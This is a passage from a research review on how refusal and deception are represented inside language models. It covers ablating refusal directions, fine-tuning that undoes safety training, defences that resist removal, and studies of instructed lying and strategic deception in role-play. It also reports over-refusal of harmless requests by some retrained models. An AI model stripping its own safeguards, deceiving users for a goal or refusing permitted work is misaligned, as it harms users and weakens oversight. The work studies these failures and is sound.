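Editing a direction may also fail to control refusal if the edit covers too little of the network. In a separate test on OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from the residual stream after just one layer. Of 100 harmful requests, 17 changed from refusal to compliance but 33 changed the other way, so refusals rose from 62% to 78%. Removing random directions switched no responses between refusal and compliance. Later layers could have added the refusal direction back, which would explain why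 refusal survived but not why it increased.

### Why the number of directions does not measure redundancy

Suppose researchers find two directions, A and B, that are both related to refusal. The table shows what the model would do in three cases.

| | Either direction is enough | Refusal needs both | Each serves different requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove A | Refuses all harmful requests | Refuses none | Refuses only the requests that use B |
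| Remove B | Refuses all harmful requests | Refuses none | Refuses only the requests that use A |
| Remove both | Refuses none | Refuses none | Refuses none |
| Add A to a harmless request | Refuses | Complies | Refuses |

Refusal has two dimensions in every column, but it is redundant only in the first column. If refusal needs both directions, the second makes it more fragile, because removing either one stops refusal. If the directions produce refusals of different requests, neither can replace the other.

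As with heads, only removing both directions at once can distinguish two interchangeable directions from two irrelevant ones. Adding a direction, usually called steering, is less informative than removing one, because adding either direction causes refusal whether the two are interchangeable or serve different requests.

Real directions also overlap, as measured by their cosine similarity c. Removing A leaves √(1 − c²) of B's length. At a cosine of 0.5, 87% of B's length remains, so B is nearly intact. At 0.9, only 44% remains, so removing A is already close to removing both.

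*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) challenged the view that a single direction mediates refusal. According to a summary in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), it found several independent directions that mediate refusal, and multi-dimensional "concept cones" of them. It also showed that directions at right angles need not be independent when researchers intervene on them. Later layers can compute one direction from another, so removing the first may remove both.

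If "mediate" has the meaning that Arditi and colleagues gave it, removing any one of these independent directions stops refusal. Each direction would then be necessary for refusal rather than a backup for the others, which would count against redundancy.

### Eleven categories of refusal

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, estimated separate directions in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B for 11 categories of request that a model might decline. Some requests were harmful, such as those for hate speech or help with crimes. Others were incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the idea that it has a body and a personal life.

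In Gemma, the cosine between two categories' directions ranged from −0.06 to 0.92. The directions for safety categories were mostly similar to each other, as were those for categories concerning missing information or abilities. Repeated estimates of the same category's direction had an average cosine of at least 0.95, so noise does not explain the differences between categories, but the choice of prompts may explain some of them. The direction for requests beyond the model's abilities had a cosine of 0.69 with the direction for harmful requests from the same dataset, but only 0.30 with the direction for harmful requests from another dataset.

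The categories also share many SAE features. For each category, Joad and colleagues ranked the 16,384 features at a given layer by how much more often they were active on refused requests than on benign requests the model answered, and kept the top 1,000. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of these, depending on the layer, whereas two random lists would share about 61. Joad and colleagues also report that 878 to 893 features appeared in all 11 lists. The two ranges cannot both be correct, because any two lists must share at least the features that appear in all 11.

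Lists this long probably make the sharing look greater than it is. In the autoencoder that Khindkar and Povarova used for the same model, only about 91 features are active at a time. Many of the 1,000 may therefore barely distinguish refused requests from answered ones, and categories could share them only because of how the ranking breaks ties.

Steering along each direction had similar effects, which Joad and colleagues compare to turning a single knob. At the highest strength in Gemma, every direction made the model refuse around 90% or more of all requests, including benign ones. Refusal rates that high make differences between directions hard to see. At a lower strength, the model refused between 38% and 82% of benign requests, depending on the direction. In Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests had no clear effect even at the highest strength.

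The directions differed more consistently in how they made Gemma refuse. Steering along the direction for requests that treat the model as a person made Gemma cite its own limitations in every refusal. When steered along the direction for crime, Gemma cited harm, ethics or the law in 88% of refusals.

Removing directions gives better evidence about redundancy. When Joad and colleagues removed one safety-derived direction from Gemma, refusals in the safety categories fell from 100% to between 0% and 15%. In the four categories about missing information or abilities, 34–45% of refusals remained. More than half of the refusals in those four categories therefore depended on the safety direction, and the rest depended on something else. This is consistent with Gemma using both a shared direction and separate directions for different kinds of requests.

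They also removed each category's own direction and tested Gemma on a mixed set of requests from all 11 categories. Removing the direction for crime stopped 14% of refusals, and removing any one of the other ten stopped at most 4%. These weak results probably reflect how well each direction was estimated, and are unlikely to mean that the directions back each other up. One of the weak directions came from a general safety dataset, and removing it stopped 2% of refusals. Removing another direction, estimated from a different selection of requests in the same dataset, stopped 76%, so removing a single direction can be enough to stop most refusals.

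Joad and colleagues interpret their results for directions estimated from a mixture of all 11 categories as further evidence of a shared core. In their summary, they report that removing such a direction stopped 70–87% of refusals, depending on the model, but their detailed results give those figures for directions estimated in other ways. Removing mixed directions, five per model, stopped 35–46% of refusals on average. These experiments removed only one direction at a time, so they cannot show whether the remaining refusals depend on the other categories' directions.

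### Shared and separate directions

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) used more tightly controlled prompts to compare refusals because the model lacks the knowledge to answer with refusals because an answer would be unsafe. Each of their 213 sets contained one request of each kind and a minimally edited, answerable version of both, all on the same topic and in the same format. They took the difference of means between the refused and answerable versions.

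In six models (three standard ones and a retrained version of each), the cosine between the two directions was 0.70–0.79 at the layer where they were most similar. Son and colleagues also report that 0.92–0.95 of each direction's length lies along a common direction halfway between them. These values follow from the cosine, so they are not separate evidence, and even two directions at right angles would give 0.71.

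Classifiers trained to separate safety-based refusals from answerable requests were 80–86% accurate on knowledge-based refusals, but those trained on knowledge-based refusals were only 58–63% accurate on safety-based ones. Son and colleagues propose that a mechanism shared by both kinds of refusal first determines that the model will refuse, and later layers then add the reason.

If so, removing the shared direction should weaken both kinds of refusal, and removing what is specific to one kind should mainly change its wording. Son and colleagues tested how the directions affect behaviour by steering models along them, which generally increased refusals, but by very different amounts across models. Their results support a shared direction but do not show whether either kind of refusal could still occur without it.

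Khindkar and Povarova looked for parts of the refusal direction in Gemma-2-9B. They estimated one direction for harmful requests and another for questions about the model, such as "What is your system prompt?" The two directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.25. The researchers then removed the 250 SAE features most closely associated with each direction.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
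|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Associated with harmful requests | 55% | 100% |
| Associated with questions about the model | 95% | 35% |

This is the clearest example of directions that control refusal of different requests. Neither set of features can fully replace the other, since removing either one weakened one kind of refusal even though the other set was still in place. But each result comes from only 10 to 20 prompts, and the fall to 35% overstates the effect, because many of the lost refusals became evasive answers that disclosed little more than the refusals had.

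Khindkar and Povarova describe the difference-of-means direction as a mixture of these two directions. That description fits the direction for harmful requests, which has a cosine of 0.68 with the difference-of-means direction. It fits the other direction less well, since that cosine is 0.24 and only about 6% of the direction's squared length (the square of 0.24) lies along the difference-of-means direction.

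The two also follow different patterns across layers. On a compliance scale from 0 to 5, removing the features for harmful requests raised compliance with those requests by 0.05 at layer 9, 0.85 at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. For questions about the model, the corresponding increases were 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20, and that layer 20 increase was not reliably different from zero.

Khindkar and Povarova take this as evidence for two separate circuits rather than two detectors that feed one refusal mechanism. But two detectors at different depths would also produce different profiles. At layer 31, removing the features for harmful requests also raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65, which we would expect if the two kinds of refusal share a late stage.

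The same request can also involve different neurons depending on how the model is asked to respond. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave eight models harmful requests either as ordinary conversation or as tasks to carry out with software tools. All eight refused less often with tools, by 16 to 84 percentage points.

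In seven of the models, Rodríguez and colleagues identified the neurons that contributed more to the internal signal of harm in one setting than in the other. Ablating one setting's neurons weakened the signal in that setting more than ablating the other setting's neurons did. This suggests that the signal depends on partly separate pathways in different settings, although the comparison measured the harm signal that precedes refusal, not refusal itself.

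### Reasoning models

The single-direction method largely failed on GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that writes a chain of thought before answering. Reblitz-Richardson estimated the model's refusal direction in three ways and removed each in turn.

| Where the direction was estimated | Result on held-out refusals |
|---|---|
| End of the prompt | 4% changed to coherent compliance |
| Last token of the chain of thought | None changed |
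| Average over the chain of thought | 88% stopped, but the output was incoherent |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in this model is distributed and has no single-direction bottleneck. That is plausible, but the same results would follow if several directions could each be enough to produce refusal, if different requests used different directions, or if the directions were poorly estimated. Joad and colleagues' results show how much the quality of an estimate can matter. Removing several directions together, while checking that the output stays coherent, would help distinguish these explanations.

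The chain of thought may also help to maintain refusal. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, steered another reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, away from refusal. Steering reversed 39% of refusals when they kept the original chain of thought, 70% when they deleted it, and 94% when the model wrote a new one under steering. After the steering stopped, the new chain of thought alone still reversed about 45% of refusals, or 48% of the effect it had with steering.

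These figures come close to a test of changing the activations and the text separately and together. Steering alone reversed 39% of refusals and the new text alone reversed about 45%. The sum, about 84%, is not far below the 94% reversed by changing both. If the activations and the text were full backups for each other, changing only one would reverse few refusals. They look more like two contributions that add up, or like supports for different refusals.

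GPT-OSS's refusals also depend on its reasoning. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into its chain of thought, the model refused all 7 benign requests and complied with 6 of 10 requests that it normally refused. But a poor estimate of the refusal direction, or the existence of more than one direction that can produce refusal, seems a likelier explanation than reasoning for why removing a direction had so little effect. GPT-OSS presumably wrote its chain of thought with the direction already removed, and steering worked best on the DeepSeek model under similar conditions.

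## Training experiments: what makes refusal more or less redundant

Ablating a finished model can show how redundant its refusals are, but not why. To find out, researchers can change how a model learns to refuse and then repeat the ablation.

### Reasons to expect more backups or fewer

Refusal covers many kinds of request, so a model may learn separate ways of recognizing fraud, violence and hate speech. These may overlap enough that when one is ablated, another can still trigger a refusal. If so, refusals should survive ablation best for requests that are harmful in several ways at once. But this variety could also produce pathways that never overlap.

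Developers also train models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) found that four kinds of jailbreak push a model's activations away from the refusal direction, and that restoring the usual value along that direction mostly stopped them from working. Training a model to refuse such prompts is a little like training it to refuse without its refusal direction, which should reward backup mechanisms. Models trained against attacks should then keep more refusals after ablation.

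Model size is a third possible reason, though the available evidence is against it. Much of the work on benchmark circuits uses small models such as GPT-2 small, while the refusal experiments use models with billions of parameters, which have more room for duplicate circuits. If size were the reason, redundancy should grow with size for any behaviour. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) cites a comparison of 24 open models in which susceptibility to losing the refusal direction did not depend on size. The best predictors were the safety-training method and the architecture.

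The way refusal is trained also gives a reason to expect fewer backups. Models learn induction and factual recall during pretraining, but developers add refusal afterwards, with brief fine-tuning that often penalizes large departures from the original model. *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025) names this penalty as one cause of superficial safety training. Training that changes the model as little as possible should produce one small mechanism that is easy to undo.

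### How little ordinary refusal training changes

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compares two chat models with their base models. For 330 harmful requests paired with harmful answers, it measures how much each chat model's predictions differ from its base model's at each token of the answer. The difference is far larger at the first few tokens than at later ones, a pattern the paper calls shallow safety alignment.

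The refusals were also uniform, with Llama-2-7B-Chat beginning 96% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model had no safety training, but when Qi and colleagues started its answers with one of five such phrases, harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%. Refusal training could therefore achieve most of its effect only by making these openings more likely. Refusal training was also easy to undo, since six steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples raised the chat model's harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%.

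This fits the prediction for brief, late training, but a shallow refusal may still have backups. In a shallowly aligned model, ten interchangeable attention heads might each be able to produce "I cannot", even if nothing in the model can stop a harmful answer once it has begun.

Models seem to have the information they need to refuse partway through a harmful answer. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that inserting the tokens that mark the start of the assistant's turn partway through an answer can trigger a refusal, and that activations at those tokens separate harmful from harmless content. Without the inserted tokens, the model mostly does not use this information. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current alignment as shallow, but finds that in a model trained to assess each request before deciding whether to answer, the changes from training spread across the whole assessment and peak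 near the decision.

Two other studies, both summarized by Young, suggest that fine-tuning bypasses harmful capabilities without erasing them. In one, direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, taught the model to avoid writing toxic text but left its ability to do so intact. In the other, safety fine-tuning made a minimal change to MLP weights that steered unsafe inputs towards directions that don't affect those weights' output. The harmful behaviour therefore remains available if the bypass fails, but neither study shows how many components the bypass has.

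### Repetitive refusals and a single direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes that refusal becomes concentrated in one direction because refusals tend to start with the same word. Suppose a model is learning to begin its answer with token r. At the last layer, the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activation is

gradient = (average output vector, weighted by the model's predictions) − (output vector of r).

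Training moves activations against the gradient, towards the output vector of r. The training examples all push in roughly the same direction if every refusal begins with "I", and in more varied directions if refusals begin in many ways. Labunets measures this spread by stable rank, roughly the number of directions that share the variation. The stable rank of the first tokens themselves is 1 divided by the frequency of the most common one, so it is 1 if all refusals start with the same token and 16 if they are evenly divided among 16 first tokens.

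To test this, Labunets trained versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. Among versions that refused about 60% of the questions, those with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction stopped fewer of their refusals. Since the questions were harmless, the difference came from the form of the refusals and not from the danger of the subject.

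The result does not show that the model had backups. Refusal would also withstand the removal of one direction if it were spread over several, or if different questions used different directions, and Labunets did not test removing several at once. The model had also learned to refuse harmful requests before the experiment.

Further ordinary training did not seem to make refusal more redundant. In the same model's released checkpoints, removing the refusal direction stopped more refusals after preference training than after the supervised fine-tuning that preceded it.

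### Training a model to refuse without its refusal direction

Yu and colleagues turned ablation into a training method called ReFAT. They fine-tuned three models on 5,000 harmful requests paired with refusals and 5,000 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. During training, they removed the refusal direction on some of the harmful requests and re-estimated it every four steps. As a control, they fine-tuned the models on the same data without removing the direction. The table shows how often each version gave harmful answers when the direction was removed after training.

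| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 51% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 70% | 21% |
| Gemma-7B | 93% | 44% | 19% |

More refusal training alone made almost no difference in Llama but accounted for most of the improvement in Gemma. ReFAT lowered MMLU scores by at most 0.7 points and conversation scores by at most 0.26 on a ten-point scale.

DeepRefusal, a later method, removes one fixed direction at randomly chosen layers and tokens. In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) combined this with training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. They tested the result by removing the original model's refusal direction and, separately, a new direction estimated from the retrained model. In Llama-3-8B, they also varied the probability of removal during training.

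| Probability of removal in training | Harmful answers, original direction removed | Harmful answers, new direction removed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 56.6% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 11.1% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.4% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At a probability of 0.3, refusal no longer depended on the model's original direction but still depended on the new one. Refusal may have moved to the new direction, or the model may have kept the old direction, A, and added a backup, B. The second case would give the same result if harmful requests activate both, because the difference of means would then point along A + B, and removing it would remove both. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to remove only the part of the new direction that is perpendicular to the old one.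 If the model still refused, the old direction would still be working.

At 0.5 and above, removing either direction had little effect. Removing directions that Xie and colleagues constructed in three other ways also had little effect on Llama-3-8B, so its refusals no longer seem to depend on any direction these methods can find. Llama-2-7B was less robust. None of its answers were harmful when they removed the original direction, but 37% were when they removed the new one.

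DeepRefusal barely changed Llama-3-8B's MMLU score, but lowered its score on a mathematics test from 75.4 to 72.4 and its conversation score from 6.9 to 5.9. It also made the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. In a separate evaluation, *Addition by Subtraction* (Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, 2026) reported that the DeepRefusal model refused 48% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, compared with 5% for the original model.

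Re-estimating the direction during training worked in ReFAT but not in Xie and colleagues' experiment, where removing the new direction afterwards still led to harmful answers 76% of the time. Their version also failed on 76% of requests when the answer began with harmful text, even though ordinary training on such answers had reduced that figure to 3%, so something else may have gone wrong in that run.

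Training against other attacks gives weaker protection. Yu and colleagues tested three other kinds of adversarial training on Llama-3-8B, and removing the refusal direction still produced harmful answers 37–45% of the time. They tested one alternative on Gemma-7B, and it did worse than ordinary refusal training (64% harmful answers against 44%).

One of these alternatives, latent adversarial training, disturbs a model's internal activations during training. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) expected it to spread refusal out in Llama-2-7B. Refusal became more concentrated instead, with the two largest components of the difference between harmful and harmless requests rising from about 54% of the variation to 74%. After they removed each model's own refusal direction, the standard model still refused 20% of requests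 and the latent adversarially trained model 17%, a difference small enough to be noise. A model trained against disturbances to its input embeddings refused 38%. The prediction that training against attacks adds redundancy therefore holds mainly when the training disturbance resembles the later ablation.

### Longer refusals

Changing what refusals say can also help, without ablation during training. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on 4,289 refusals that each gave a neutral overview of the topic, declined the request, and explained why. They mixed in 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers to preserve the models' other abilities. They then removed the most effective refusal direction they could find from each model's weights.

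| Model | Original model, refusals after removal | Extended-refusal model, refusals after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 20.7% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% |

Extended-refusal training lowered MMLU scores by 0.6 to 1.3 points. Removing refusal then did more damage to the extended-refusal models than to the originals. In Llama-2-7B, for example, it cut the MMLU score by 4.6 points, compared with 0.7 in the original model. Abu Shairah and colleagues infer that refusal had become more entangled with general ability, which makes it harder to remove cleanly but does not give it a backup mechanism.

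Removing the direction also reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests by 10–18% in the extended-refusal models, compared with 26–38% in the original models. Other directions therefore still separated the two kinds of request.

Three features of the experiment could exaggerate the benefit. It had no control with the same amount of training on short refusals. The researchers estimated each direction from the prompt, but these models give a neutral overview before they refuse, so the direction may have missed whatever produces the later refusal. And the judge classified answers as safe or unsafe, so an answer that stopped after the overview could have counted as a refusal.

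### Removing components during training

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, switched off random attention heads during safety training. Before this training, ablating a moderate number of the heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction made models much more harmful. Afterwards, the models withstood the loss of more heads. Wang and colleagues once suspected that this kind of dropout created the IOI backups. McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair also occurs without dropout, but dropout still seems able to create redundancy.

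*Addition by Subtraction* targets specific neurons instead. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko identified the MLP neurons whose activations differed most between closely matched harmful and harmless prompts. They froze these neurons and removed the highest-ranked ones, then trained the rest of the model with DPO to prefer safe answers. As training continued, they removed more of the original set until all of it was gone, then restored every neuron at the end. *NeuronGuard* (2026), by contrast, identifies the safety neurons again as refusal moves to new ones.

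Dashtbani and Dmitrienko then searched the retrained models for safety neurons, using the original search method and a different one, and pruned the neurons they found. They also removed the refusal direction. The table shows harm scores before and after retraining, where 0 means a refusal or a useless answer and 1 means a specific, convincing harmful answer.

| Model | Original search method | Different search method | Refusal direction removed |
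|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 to 0.23 | 0.50 to 0.05 | 0.80 to 0.08 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 to 0.11 | 0.84 to 0.03 | 0.75 to 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 to 0.33 | 0.79 to 0.37 | 0.57 to 0.30 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.79 to 0.13 | 0.89 to 0.44 | 0.70 to 0.09 |

Tripling the number of pruning rounds raised the scores in the first column only to between 0.25 and 0.39. MMLU scores fell by at most 3.2 points, and refusals of harmless requests stayed at or below 4%.

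Controls on Gemma-2-2B show that the choice of neurons mattered. Retraining without any pruning lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52, and pruning random neurons during training lowered it to 0.50. The full method lowered it to 0.23, so retraining alone accounts for about 40% of the improvement. Removing all the safety neurons at the start was less effective than the full method (0.38), perhaps because the model had little refusal behaviour left to build on.

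It is not clear whether the retrained models have a second refusal mechanism or a stronger version of the first. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that the model may have relied on original safety neurons that the search missed, and that training could have strengthened those neurons. They did not directly measure how widely refusal had spread.

The harm scores in the last column of the table stayed low even with the refusal direction removed. This is evidence that training added something new, because if it had only recruited more neurons to write along the same direction, removing that direction would still have stopped refusal. But DPO also makes harmful answers less likely, so the models may have become less likely to comply without gaining another way to refuse. The harm score can't distinguish this from a new way of refusing, because a useless answer scores the same as a refusal.

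The most likely result seems to be a partly new mechanism alongside the old one. To test whether the two back each other up, researchers would need to prune the original neurons from the final model, then restore them and prune the newly important ones, and finally prune both sets. If the mechanisms do back each other up, refusal should survive when either set is pruned alone but fail when both are pruned.

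### Surviving ablation without a backup

A model can also resist ablation because the researcher has removed the wrong direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) edits a model's weights to disguise the activations that lead to refusal, then adjusts the components that take them as input so that the model behaves as before. This makes the refusal direction harder to estimate but doesn't give the model a second way to refuse. It raised the refusal score after ablation by 2 points in Llama-3-8B and 15 in Gemma-2-9B.

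Something similar may have happened with circuit breakers, a method that trains models to disrupt internal states that lead to harmful output. In Xie and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, removing a direction estimated from the retrained model led to harmful answers only 1.2% of the time, compared with 48% when they removed the original model's direction. The better-chosen direction disabled much of a safeguard that would look highly redundant from the 1.2% figure alone.

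### Training recipe or subject matter?

These experiments suggest that redundancy depends more on how a model learns a behaviour than on whether the behaviour concerns safety. In its released form, Llama-2-7B kept 21% of its refusals after ablation, but it kept 93% after training on longer refusals. ReFAT and its control trained Llama-3-8B on the same requests and answers, but how often the model gave harmful answers after ablation differed by a factor of five. Labunets produced a similar pattern with harmless chemistry questions.

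Young's own experiments also fit this view. Young compared older and newer releases in five pairs of open models. Whether the newer release kept more refusals after researchers tried to remove them depended on the pair and the method. Training and architecture both changed between releases, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

There is strong evidence that training can change how well refusal survives a given ablation. There is weaker evidence on whether the surviving refusals come from true backups, because most tests remove a single direction and few remove the old and new mechanisms separately. Nearly all the retrained models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the largest models, whose developers seldom publish their full training methods.

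All of these experiments train refusal, so the comparison with benchmark tasks remains untested. A direct test would fine-tune one model on indirect object identification while ablating its name mover heads, and fine-tune a copy on the same prompts without ablation. If redundancy depends on the training recipe rather than on whether the behaviour is safety-relevant, the first model should develop stronger backups than the second.

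## Experiments on lying and deception

"Deception" covers several behaviours that may have little in common inside a model. In lying on instruction, the model answers falsely because the prompt tells it to. In strategic deception, the model misleads someone to serve a goal given in the prompt, without being asked to lie. A backdoor is a response that someone has trained the model to give only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Researchers have suppressed each of these by changing a small share of a model's attention heads. Whether this means that deception has few backups depends on how they changed the heads and how they measured success.

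### Pasting honest activations into a lying model

In *Localizing Lying in Llama*, Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) ran an early experiment on instructed lying. They asked Llama-2-70b-chat whether simple statements were true or false, using only statements that a smaller model judged correctly with high confidence. On scientific facts, the model was right 96% of the time with an honest prompt and 4% of the time when told always to give the wrong answer. Guessing would give about 50%, so the model must have used the right answer to pick the wrong one.

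The researchers recorded the heads' activations in the honest run and pasted them into the lying run at the last 25 tokens. Doing this for all 320 heads in layers 19 to 23 raised accuracy to about 64%. They then left out one head at a time and found 46 that lowered accuracy on a sample of 50 statements when omitted. Patching only those 46, which are 0.9% of the model's heads, raised accuracy on the full set of facts to 83%. Patching some of the other 274 heads had presumably lowered accuracy.

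Classifiers trained on the heads' activations suggest why these layers matter. In earlier layers, the model represents whether a statement is true in much the same way whether or not it is lying. After about layer 23, lying often reverses this representation, as if the model first judged the statement and then negated the result.

Patching the 46 heads also worked on other topics and prompts, but unevenly. With the original lying instruction, it raised accuracy to 72% on statements about companies but only to 40% on inventions, where the honest model scored 81%. With an instruction to answer "in an inaccurate manner", the patched model got only 30% of the company statements right.

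Campbell and colleagues also pasted lying activations into the honest run, so their results include all four runs needed to calculate the interaction measure that Vaidyanathan and colleagues used on the IOI circuit. The noising effect is how much lying falls when the 46 heads receive honest activations, and the denoising effect is how much lying rises when the honest model receives lying activations. The table shows accuracy on company statements, where the honest model scored 98%, and the interaction in percentage points.

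| Instruction to the lying model | Lying run | Lying run with honest heads | Honest run with lying heads | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the wrong answer | 3% | 72% | 9% | −20 |
| Manipulate the user with incorrect answers | 2% | 60% | 4% | −36 |
| Answer in a lying manner | 1% | 98% | 79% | +78 |
| Answer in a deceptive manner | 2% | 98% | 95% | +92 |

A negative interaction is a sign of redundancy. When told to manipulate the user, the model still answered 40% of the statements wrongly after its 46 heads received honest activations, so other components could sustain some of the lying. The large positive values are consistent with an AND gate. When told to answer deceptively, the model lied only when both the 46 heads and something else contributed. The same heads and statements therefore give opposite results under different instructions, though scoring answers only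 as right or wrong may exaggerate the differences.

### Why patching can hide a backup

Patching honest activations into a head removes its contribution to lying and also adds a contribution to telling the truth. Suppose a model lies whenever its lying score is above zero, and a backup outside the patched heads can also support the lie.

| | Patched heads | Backup | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
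| Lying run | +3 | +2 | +5 | Lie |
| Heads deleted | 0 | +2 | +2 | Lie |
| Honest activations patched in | −3 | +2 | −1 | Truth |

The backup can keep the model lying if the heads are deleted, but not if they push the output towards the truth. A successful patch therefore shows that the heads can control the answer, but it rules out only backups strong enough to outweigh the honest signal from the patched heads.

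In the true-or-false experiment, that signal may also contain the answer. Both runs use the same statement, so the honest activations could carry "this is true" or even the word "True" to later layers without affecting whatever makes the model lie. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the reversal they observed could involve truth, the intention to lie, or just the answer tokens.

### Deleting heads instead

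Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Lie?*, avoided this problem by setting heads to zero. They also studied lying on instruction, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and short factual questions such as "What is the capital of Australia?" They used questions that the model got wrong less than 10% of the time when answering honestly and more than 90% of the time when told to lie. They first found the head whose removal reduced lying the most, then the head whose removal reduced it most in combination with the first, and so on. Removing 12 of the 1,024 heads lowered the error rate when the model was told to lie to about the rate when it answered honestly.

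Their measure of lying is one minus the probability of the correct answer, so a damaged model that produced nonsense would still get a high lying score. The fall in this score therefore means that the model went back to giving correct answers, which is better evidence than if it had only stopped lying.

On these questions, no backup outside the 12 heads was strong enough to keep the model lying. The 12 may include backups for each other, because the search measured each new head with the previous ones already removed. The search could also have missed a smaller set, since greedy searches can overlook interchangeable heads, so 12 is an upper limit on how many heads must be removed to stop the lying in this setting. The model might use different heads for another kind of question or another reason to lie.

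Other interventions suggest that instructed lying involves several steps in series. Huan and colleagues switched off MLP layers in the first half of the network at the formatting tokens that separate the user's question from a chat model's answer. The model then often told the truth despite being instructed to lie, but the intervention had little effect when it was answering honestly. Information about the subject of the question moves to the formatting tokens around layer 10, followed by information about words such as "lie" around layers 11 and 12. The result moves to the last token before the answer around layer 13. Blocking any of these steps disrupted the lie. If the whole process had parallel backups, the model would have kept lying, but each step could still be shared among several heads.

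These steps may not be specific to lying. The 12 heads might carry any unusual instruction to the place where the model produces its answer, in which case removing them makes the model ignore the instruction without affecting its ability to deceive. Removing the same heads while telling the model to answer in French, for example, would help test this.

The side effects of removing the heads are mostly unknown. Huan and colleagues give one example of the effect on longer answers, in which the intact model described Jeff Bezos as a cook from New Orleans and the model without its top 20 heads correctly called him the founder of Amazon. Their measurements of side effects are for a different intervention, which steered six layers along a direction that separates honest from lying prompts. Steering towards honesty raised the share of honest answers from 20% to 60% when the model was told to lie,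 and lowered its MMLU score from 61.3% to between 59.4% and 59.7%. In simulated sales conversations, it generally made the model more honest about the product's faults and less persuasive.

*Gotta Catch them all* (2026) studied sycophancy and, unlike the lying studies above, ablated heads in pairs as well as singly. It identified three heads in two layers as "mutually substitutable" backups. Sycophancy is not the same as lying, but it often involves endorsing something false, so lying could have similar backups that didn't show up in the lying studies.

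### The sentence at which a model commits to deceiving

In *The Point of No Return* (2026), Merrill and Srivastava studied strategic deception in models that reason before they act. They used GPT-OSS-20B and three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. The models played roles in five settings where deception could be advantageous.

| Setting | What counts as deceptive |
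|---|---|
| Bluff, a card game | Announcing cards other than those played |
| Maze guide, paid per instruction | Recommending a move that is not on a shortest path |
| Investment adviser, paid by commission | Recommending a product that is worse for the client but pays the most |
| Used-car seller | Concealing or playing down a known defect |
| Job candidate negotiating an offer | Falsely claiming to have a better offer |

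The models were not prompted to deceive. The rules of each setting determined the labels, which do not always indicate an intention to deceive. For example, a guide that makes an honest mistake in the maze counts as deceptive, as Merrill and Srivastava acknowledge.

To find where a model commits to deceiving, they cut its reasoning off after a given sentence, let the model continue from there 50 times, and counted how many continuations ended in deception. Let p(k) be that share after sentence k. The change due to the sentence is

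Δ(k) = p(k) − p(k − 1).

A sentence is a commitment point if Δ(k) is above 0.3, which is about three standard errors with 50 continuations. Testing every sentence would be slow, so they first used a binary search to find roughly where p(k) rises above one half. They then ran eight more rounds of measurements where the rise was steepest.

In a typical case from the card game, the model weighs its tactics for several sentences, then writes a sentence that begins "Putting it all together, I think the best course of action is". The share of deceptive continuations jumps at that sentence. The first such commitment point came, on average, 57–67% of the way through the reasoning. But only 16% of GPT-OSS's deceptive reasoning traces had one, and the highest share for any model was 58%. The experiments on heads used only these sharp commitments, so they leave out deception that builds up gradually.

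### Choosing the heads and testing them elsewhere

At each commitment point, Merrill and Srivastava took the deceptive sentence and an honest alternative that the model had produced from the same preceding text. They ran the model on the deceptive sentence while replacing the activations of selected heads, token by token, with those from the honest continuation. The score is the percentage fall in the average probability of the sentence's tokens,

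reduction = 100 × (1 − e^(L′ − L)),

where L is the average log-probability per token in the intact model and L′ is the same with the heads patched.

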